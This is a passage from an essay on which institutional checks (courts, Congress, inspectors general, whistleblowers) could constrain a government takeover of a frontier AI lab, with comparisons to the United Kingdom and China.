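Courts can stop an unlawful takeover, as the steel case shows, and Anthropic won one of its two cases over the supply chain designation. Courts are less likely to enforce containment afterwards, because somebody has to sue first. A company the government owns won't sue its owner, and a citizen would struggle to show a personal injury from a badly isolated model that nobody outside has seen. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

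Congress has more direct power because it controls the money. It could fund a programme only while an independent body certified that its sites were isolated. The letter to Lutnick was a request, which is much weaker than a condition on funding. The members asked 12 good questions and set a deadline of June 26, but Lutnick could restore access without answering any of them in public.

Inspectors general can enter secret sites, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

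Staff are the people most likely to notice a forbidden cable or a copied model. US law lets intelligence employees take an urgent concern to Congress, but the complaint normally passes through an inspector general and the head of the agency. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back such a complaint for weeks. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump has chosen Clayton, the current director, to lead his new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. This strengthens the case for letting staff go straight to Congress.

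None of these checks is strong alone. The most promising combination is a civilian regulator with the legal power to suspend work, like the one that halted research at Fort Detrick, and a legislature willing to withhold money if the work continues anyway. Both would have to be in place before the takeover, because a government that had just acquired a powerful secret programme would have little reason to create them.

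### The United Kingdom and China

British ministers can get new powers quickly if Parliament agrees. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting the government direct the running of steelworks. British courts can't strike down such a law, and staff who reveal official secrets can't defend themselves by arguing that disclosure was in the public interest. But the country's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. A British takeover might secure the London offices and many of the researchers but leave the model weights on servers abroad.

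The Chinese state can direct a company without owning it. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company has little chance of fighting an order as Anthropic did. The state has much less control over models whose weights are public. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, and the state cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
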